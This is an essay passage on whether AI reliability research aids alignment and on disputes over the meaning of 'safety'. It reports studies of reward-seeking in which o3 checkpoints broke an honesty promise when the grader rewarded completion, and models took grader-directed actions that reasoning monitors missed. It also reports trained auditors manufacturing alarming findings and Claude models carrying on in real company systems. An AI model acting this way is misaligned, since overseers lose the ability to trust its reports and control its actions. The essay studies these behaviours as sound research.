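Later work qualifies the study's pessimistic conclusion about alignment benchmarks. OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and its scores improved on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, including in subject areas outside the training data. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve. Developers can therefore raise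 these scores without making a model larger. But OpenAI did so by training the traits directly, which is alignment work, so this isn't an example of reliability research helping alignment.

### When competence and intended goals come apart

A high score on an alignment benchmark can be misleading if the model behaves well only because it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its output, to reward good behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an aligned one act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

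The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, separated the grader's preferences from users' preferences by changing what a model was taught about each. They used a language model to generate thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same coding tasks, and counted how often each used the compact form. If the copy trained on the first set used it more, the model was following the grader's preferences over users'.

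Each set had to describe two opposing preferences. When early trials described only one, models assumed that other people shared it, so a model that wanted to please users might still have followed the grader's preference. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may realize that stating them there is a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

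They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while other choices, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the choice was more serious. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other.

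| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the coding tests, the researchers measured gaps in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to change. The gap here grows from about 0.75 to about 4.2 in log-odds. The late version could either keep its promise or finish the job, and its choice depended largely on its prediction of what the grader wanted.

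The o3 versions in the experiment had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The results also come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. The growth of the gap is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

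The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model side with its grader, though it does not refute the result for o3.

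Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more common in some training runs. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research quantify the training pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal.

A simple calculation shows how such a pressure could work. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, while the others earn 0.6. If training strengthens each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the share after one round is:

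(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The share keeps rising in later rounds, although nobody set out to reward thinking about the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a related idea with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average into the effect of selection and the effect of changes in the trait as it is passed on. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its later change, but not the size. This supports the equation's account of selection, but the tracked features were not goals.

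Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer has enough computing for 1,000 practice rounds and spreads them across ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets about ten. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could get practice in all 1,000 rounds in either case.

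*Physics of RL*, a post on an earlier toy model, made the same prediction. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before reward-seeking takes over. The result depends on strong assumptions, some of which the post calls unrealistic. For example, it assumes that reward-seeking gives an average advantage at the start, and that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that is thinking about the grader. One commenter objected that the toy model ignores how hard it is to learn to seek reward, and that arithmetic is also useful in many environments but is not reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mainly teach useful general skills. The o3 experiment does not settle this, because it compared different amounts of training, not different degrees of variety.

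This prediction matters for reliability research because engineers often use varied training to make systems reliable. Matni and Pappas, for example, plan to randomly vary their robot's surroundings so that it can cope with surprises. The prediction hardly applies to a walking controller, which probably has no concept of a grader. But in an agent built on a large language model, varied training could reduce mistakes in new situations while strengthening the tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary error rates would not reveal this problem, because a competent reward-seeking model can score as well as an aligned one.

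There is thus no evidence that reducing error rates improves a model's goals, and some reason to fear that it makes them worse. Researchers use different experiments to study how goals carry over to new conditions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, because nobody has a principled way to predict from an agent's training history what its goals will be in such environments.

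### Interpretability and monitoring

Interpretability research has the best-documented benefit for alignment. Reliability researchers use it to check whether a model gives right answers for the right reasons. In one well-known failure, a model trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Alignment researchers have the same problem with goals, since a model can behave as intended even though it has learned a different goal.

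Højmark and colleagues collect examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a chosen concept in a model's internal activity. The probes showed that the model distinguished environments where cheating was easy from those where it was harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward, which shows that the representation was affecting what the model did.

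These results show that interpretability helps detect concepts researchers already know to look for. They don't show that it will reveal goals nobody has thought of, though that is plausible, and Anthropic considered its internal evidence on the summer's incidents weak. The benefit also depends on what researchers examine. A grant to study how language models represent their instructions could help alignment however the grant is labeled, but a method that explains one medical classifier might not.

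Monitoring has a more limited benefit for alignment. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader. A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning would miss those cases. The monitor that Anthropic tried on Mythos 5 did much better when it looked at actions alone, so monitoring can catch some misaligned behavior.

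Many of the monitors that reliability researchers build detect something other than wrong goals, such as data unlike the training data. Monitors for unusual data would help if a model's goals went wrong only in strange conditions, but not if it pursued the wrong goal on ordinary tasks, because nothing in the input would be unusual.

Monitoring has been shown to catch some bad actions, and it plausibly helps with unusual inputs, but it doesn't correct a model's goals. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, and a reward-seeking model might behave well only where it expects a grader.

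### Adversarial testing

Security testers look for weaknesses by acting as attackers, and alignment researchers now use the same approach to search models for hidden behavior. In automated audits, researchers use one language model to prompt another across many scenarios.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to improve these auditors by training one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find hidden behaviors they had planted in target models through written instructions. Their first two reward schemes failed because they gave the auditor alignment faults of its own. It learned to manufacture alarming findings when the reward depended on how worrying the findings were, and to state conclusions it had not established when the reward was a yes-or-no judgment of success.

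Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half the training targets harmless so that the auditor would not raise false alarms. The small model's audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged harmless targets. It also learned to run controlled experiments instead of pressing the target to confess, and its skills transferred to models that had acquired hidden behaviors through training.

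The experiment shows that adversarial testing can serve alignment when testers know what they have hidden, but in real use they have no known answer to check their findings against. Rosu and Wang also acknowledge that the auditors companies use have largely failed against targets deliberately trained to resist discovery. It is therefore plausible, but not yet shown, that adversarial testing helps with goals that arise by accident.

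Work on adversarial examples, such as stickers that fool an image-recognition system, is less directly connected to alignment. A defense against the stickers keeps outsiders from misleading the system but does not change the system's objective. The work might still help with reinforcement learning, where the grader that scores a model's outputs is often an AI model too. Training in effect searches for outputs that score well, and some of these may fool the grader. A grader that is harder to fool would reward fewer wrong behaviors, but it would not stop a model from learning to pursue high scores as its main goal.

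### Formal verification

Formal verification now takes much less human effort. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs establish that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

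These proofs do not depend on Claude's honesty. Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025) that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and that the checker has been verified. If an AI system's code comes with a proof, Kleppmann would rather rely on the proof than on human review. This helps alignment because people can safely use some work from a model whose goals they do not trust.

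But, as Russell and colleagues warned, a proof is only as good as its specification. Engineers can write a good specification for preventing memory errors: the program must never read or write memory outside the areas it is allowed to use. This rule applies to almost any library, whatever its users want from it. Other specifications are easier to get wrong. For example, a sorting program should return the same items it received, in order. If the specification covers only the order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it.

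People can't write a complete specification for most of what they want. Someone who asks an AI agent to clear out an inbox probably wants to delete the advertisements and keep an unread message from a hospital. But they may also want to keep one advertisement with a discount code, and would struggle to list every such exception in advance. Even a perfect proof checker can't supply the missing conditions. The proofs also apply only to the code that Claude wrote or repaired, not to Claude's neural network, so they can't verify Claude's own goals.

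Verifying software could also plausibly help contain a misaligned model by removing flaws that the model might use to escape. It would not have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests, however, because a misconfiguration had left the network open. Formal verification has been shown to help with software that has a clear specification, including code from untrusted models, but it does not help give a model the right goals.

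### How much the benefit is worth

These differences affect how to judge NSF's safe-AI program. Even under favorable assumptions about its public money, alignment broke even only if a dollar of reliability research helped alignment at least a quarter as much as a dollar of alignment research. Nobody has measured the true rate, but a quarter looks optimistic because little of the work in the first 11 awards has been shown to help align AI systems' goals. That rate is more plausible for grants on interpretability and adversarial testing of language models, which parts of DARPA's AI Forge invite.

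Researchers could measure part of this benefit by training copies of a language model with and without a particular reliability method, then applying Højmark and colleagues' test to each copy. The test would detect only reward-seeking, not other unintended goals. Still, if the method reduced errors and made the model less dependent on the grader's preferences, a reliability grant would have improved alignment somewhat too. If errors fell but the model followed the grader's preferences more, the grant would have improved reliability while worsening alignment.

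## The opposite charge, that alignment took over the word safety

Some safety engineers think that people worried about the goals of future AI systems took over the word "safety", and that established engineering lost authority as a result. There is little evidence in government grants that engineering also lost funding to alignment, since none of the first 11 awards in NSF's safe-AI program went purely to alignment. The critics have better evidence about how organizations decide that a system is safe enough to use.

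### Safety thresholds for military systems

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers replaced established safety methods with loosely defined ones, and so lowered the standards that military systems must meet. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should estimate how many people a technology might kill, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how many deaths were tolerable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people accept.

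Engineers turn such limits into targets for equipment. One widely used scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), limits how often a protective device may fail when needed. The last column below is for a machine that would cause ten accidents a year without the device.

| Level | Failures when needed | Accidents that still happen |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | One every 1 to 10 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | One every 10 to 100 years |
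| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | One every 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | One every 1,000 to 10,000 years |

Engineers write a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies kept this term but changed its meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set a target, although they are meant to show that a system meets an existing target. Other safety cases claim that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, without stating what probability of failure would be acceptable. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack, but AI companies use the word for prompting a model until it produces something harmful. A military buyer who understands these terms in their older sense may approve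 a system that nobody has tested for its actual use.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main American case is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. The task force assessed the models' general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice. The department then created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", with few details about how it would test systems. This supports the claim that the department departed from its usual methods, but it is weaker evidence that alignment caused the departure, because testing what a model can do is different from researching what goals it has. The department also wanted to adopt AI before China did, a motive that Khlaaf and Myers West themselves emphasize.

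Khlaaf and Myers West also discuss the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. One algorithm used nearby cell-tower data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but it didn't allow for phones that were off or children who had none, so it could undercount them. Ordinary testing against real population counts should reveal such an error. The case shows how much harm weak testing can do, but they give no evidence that anyone approved the algorithm because of an AI company's definition of safety.

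The engineering scale exposes a weakness in current alignment work. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the records it reviewed. A protective device that failed that often would not reach SIL 1, the lowest level on the scale. The comparison is rough because the institute was not certifying a device for use, but it gives a buyer a clearer idea of how far to rely on such a monitor than a general promise of oversight would.

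Another part of the argument has weakened since 2025, when Khlaaf and Myers West treated the danger from models' own goals as largely speculative. In 2026, Claude models entered real companies' systems and sometimes carried on despite signs that the systems were real. But the incidents also support Khlaaf and Myers West's case for using established methods, because a traditional hazard analysis would have examined what could happen if the test network was not sealed.

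### Failures of organizations

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) look for real examples of three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. They find that the causes often lay in engineering practice and institutions, which the original descriptions largely left out.

Their example of unsafe exploration is an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, instead blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked the recordings they had of operators' behavior.

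This case fits the argument well. Nothing suggests that the car had learned the wrong goal. Better perception might have saved the woman, but Uber was testing the car on public roads because it expected the software to make mistakes. It put a person in the car to catch them but failed to check that the person was watching.

A related problem for alignment research is that a system people can always interrupt is still dangerous if its design encourages them to stop paying attention. In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time, a property alignment researchers call interruptibility, but he was not prepared to act. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

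The third case is less favorable to Raji and Dobbe. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and the project ended without doctors trusting it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe are right that the institutional setting mattered. But building a system around a poor substitute for what doctors wanted is also close to goal misspecification, so alignment terms describe part of this failure quite well.

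Three selected cases cannot show how common each cause is, and none involves an AI agent that works around restrictions. The 2026 incidents do involve one. An explanation based only on institutions would account for the unsealed network and the companies that noticed nothing, but not for why Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when it saw clearer evidence that its surroundings were real.

The two critics have kept making this argument. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) made a similar criticism of the international report that Yoshua Bengio led. If they are right, dividing money between reliability and alignment leaves out a third need, research on how organizations use and supervise AI. A study of why Uber's managers ignored their own recordings would have been hard to fit within NSF's rules, which required a technique for measuring the safety of a learning system.

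### How the meaning of "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines the claim that alignment took the word "safety" from engineers. It uses the psychological idea of "concept creep", a term Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way that concepts related to harm expand over time. "Bullying", for example, originally meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning expanded horizontally to new situations, such as adult workplaces, and vertically to milder acts, such as unrepeated ones.

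Fearnley and Habli start from the definition of safety in functional safety standards, which covers harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include effects on users' mood and mental wellbeing. On this account, people who study bias and the psychological effects of chatbots adopted the word "safety", as alignment researchers did.

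Existential risk may not be a new kind of harm. A machine that kills people because it has the wrong goal harms human health, however many people it kills. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which the engineering definition does not cover. That is true of some scenarios, but the definition already covered the part of alignment concerned with preventing deaths.

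Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the expansion is good overall. A broader meaning could push developers to state which harms their safety case covers, and for whom, but it could also leave the word too vague to guide anyone. They believe that where the word's boundaries are drawn affects how funders allocate money, but they do not examine budgets. Their evidence is definitions and statements from governments, researchers and advocacy groups. These show that people use each meaning, but not how often, or which meaning influenced a particular grant.

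Part of the disagreement over who took the word from whom comes from treating "safety" and "AI safety" as the same term. Engineers used "safety" long before alignment research existed. But Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports that for most of the preceding decade, "AI safety" belonged colloquially to a small group concerned with catastrophic risks. Members of that group could therefore also complain that others were taking over their term, and some did in 2024.

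### The dispute in the US advisory committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president on AI, warned in October 2023 that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" (NAIAC, *Statement*, 2023). In March 2024, the committee held a public meeting to examine the concept of AI safety, according to its agenda (NAIAC, 2024). Raji was one of the experts who spoke.

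Albergotti asked people on both sides about the proposal to widen the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about human extinction, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making banks' lending systems fair, because they are different problems. He suspected that people who worked on bias were broadening the term to destroy efforts against extinction. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, thought people should name the specific danger they meant.

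Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the opposite history. She said that researchers and technology companies had always used a broad definition of safety, and that Britain's new institute was trying to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) took the broad view that "AI safety is expansive" and covers near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and both technical faults and effects on society. It advised the US AI Safety Institute to work on all of these. It also found that alignment had proved difficult to measure and that the evidence for catastrophic risks was largely speculative at the time.

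NAIAC recommended substantial funding for measuring AI risks and asked specifically for more sociotechnical testing, which examines how people and institutions use a system as well as the system itself. One reason was a finding that 86% of generative AI evaluations looked only at what the system could do. NAIAC made no similar request for alignment, which is evidence against the charge that alignment had captured official thinking about safety, at least in this committee. The omission also suggests how a broad label could work against alignment, since the committee recognized that alignment was hard to measure but singled out sociotechnical testing for funding. The committee could only advise, however, so its report is not evidence of where the money went.

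Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later defended a broad definition in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), using a review of published research. They searched two databases for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords included forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed references from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a motive and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

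Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was reliability research on noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrongly labeled data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", including agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward. A middle-sized group on control included other alignment work and broader questions about safe deployment. They conclude that AI safety extends traditional safety engineering and should not be identified mainly with existential risk.

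The review is good evidence that alignment had not pushed engineering out of academic journals, but its method made that result more likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noise, and the review largely left out company research and online forums, where much alignment work appears. The search also ended in November 2023. The review does not refute the complaint that alignment dominates public discussion, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh share. They expect a broader definition of safety to attract more people and so more funding, but they do not test this.

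### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

Critics of existential-risk research often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday"; *Big bang, low bar* quotes it and disagrees. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the distraction claim depends on several causal steps. For instance, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and could also have caused the talk of extinction.

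*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

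Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The P-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

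| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5 scale) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

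The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, on average. Only one result, the lower impact rating in the second experiment, suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the 5% limit after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also remained more worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction.

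These results are strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about grants, because a participant can rate both dangers higher, but an agency with a fixed budget cannot give both more money. Participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas officials and donors may hear the same arguments for years.

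The people who award grants often make decisions that differ from what the public says it worries about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that concern rose more with harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Yet British ministers dropped bias from their institute's work, and Coefficient Giving increased its spending on AI safety mainly because it believes transformative AI may be near. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the survey result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what it means for funding and regulatory attention.

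The experiments also compared immediate harms with extinction, rather than reliability with alignment. The immediate harms included misinformation and job losses, which are not reliability problems, and a model with the wrong goal can do damage well short of extinction. To test whether alignment and reliability compete for money, researchers could give experienced grant reviewers a fixed budget and a set of proposals, and vary only the program's heading.

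### "Safety" as a political target

A broad label may also have reduced political support for the whole field. Albergotti reported this worry in March 2024, before the predicted backlash occurred. Someone who had attended the NAIAC meeting feared that grouping bioweapons with disputes over bias and content moderation would lead conservatives to see all AI safety as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced images of America's founding fathers as Black, and Albergotti reported that advocates worried such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement.

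Later that year, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Transformer reported that the committee also adopted an amendment from Senator Ted Cruz that would stop federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". This is direct evidence that a safety bill led to a dispute about equity. But the law firm DLA Piper reported that Cruz had also tried to remove the section establishing the institute, so his objections went beyond bias. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists the bill's last recorded action as its placement on the Senate calendar that December. The equity dispute may have slowed the bill, but many bills stop at that stage for other reasons.

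In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted countries to build things, including reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute this to alignment researchers changing what the word "safety" means, because nobody can build a reliable power plant without safety engineering. If they are right, speculation about machines' goals made safety easy to dismiss. Albergotti's source had expected disputes about bias to have that effect.

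The cuts governments made afterwards fit the second explanation better. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute and said it would no longer work on bias or AI-generated disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The US AI Action Plan likewise called for NIST to cut misinformation and diversity from its framework, but it recommended research on interpretability and control. In both countries, alignment lost the name "safety" and then gained new programs, while bias research explicitly lost official support.

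Even so, using "safety" more narrowly might not have kept the word in the institutes' names. Nelson had criticized Britain's institute for defining safety too narrowly, yet it dropped the word before its American counterpart did. Vance was also arguing against regulation in general, so he would have been at odds even with a safety institute that never mentioned bias.

Removing the word "safety" did not always end the disputed work. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organizations that had supported its safety institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of the administration's wider change of approach. But the list of work that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) published for the renamed group still includes the effects of bias, along with chemical and biological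 security.
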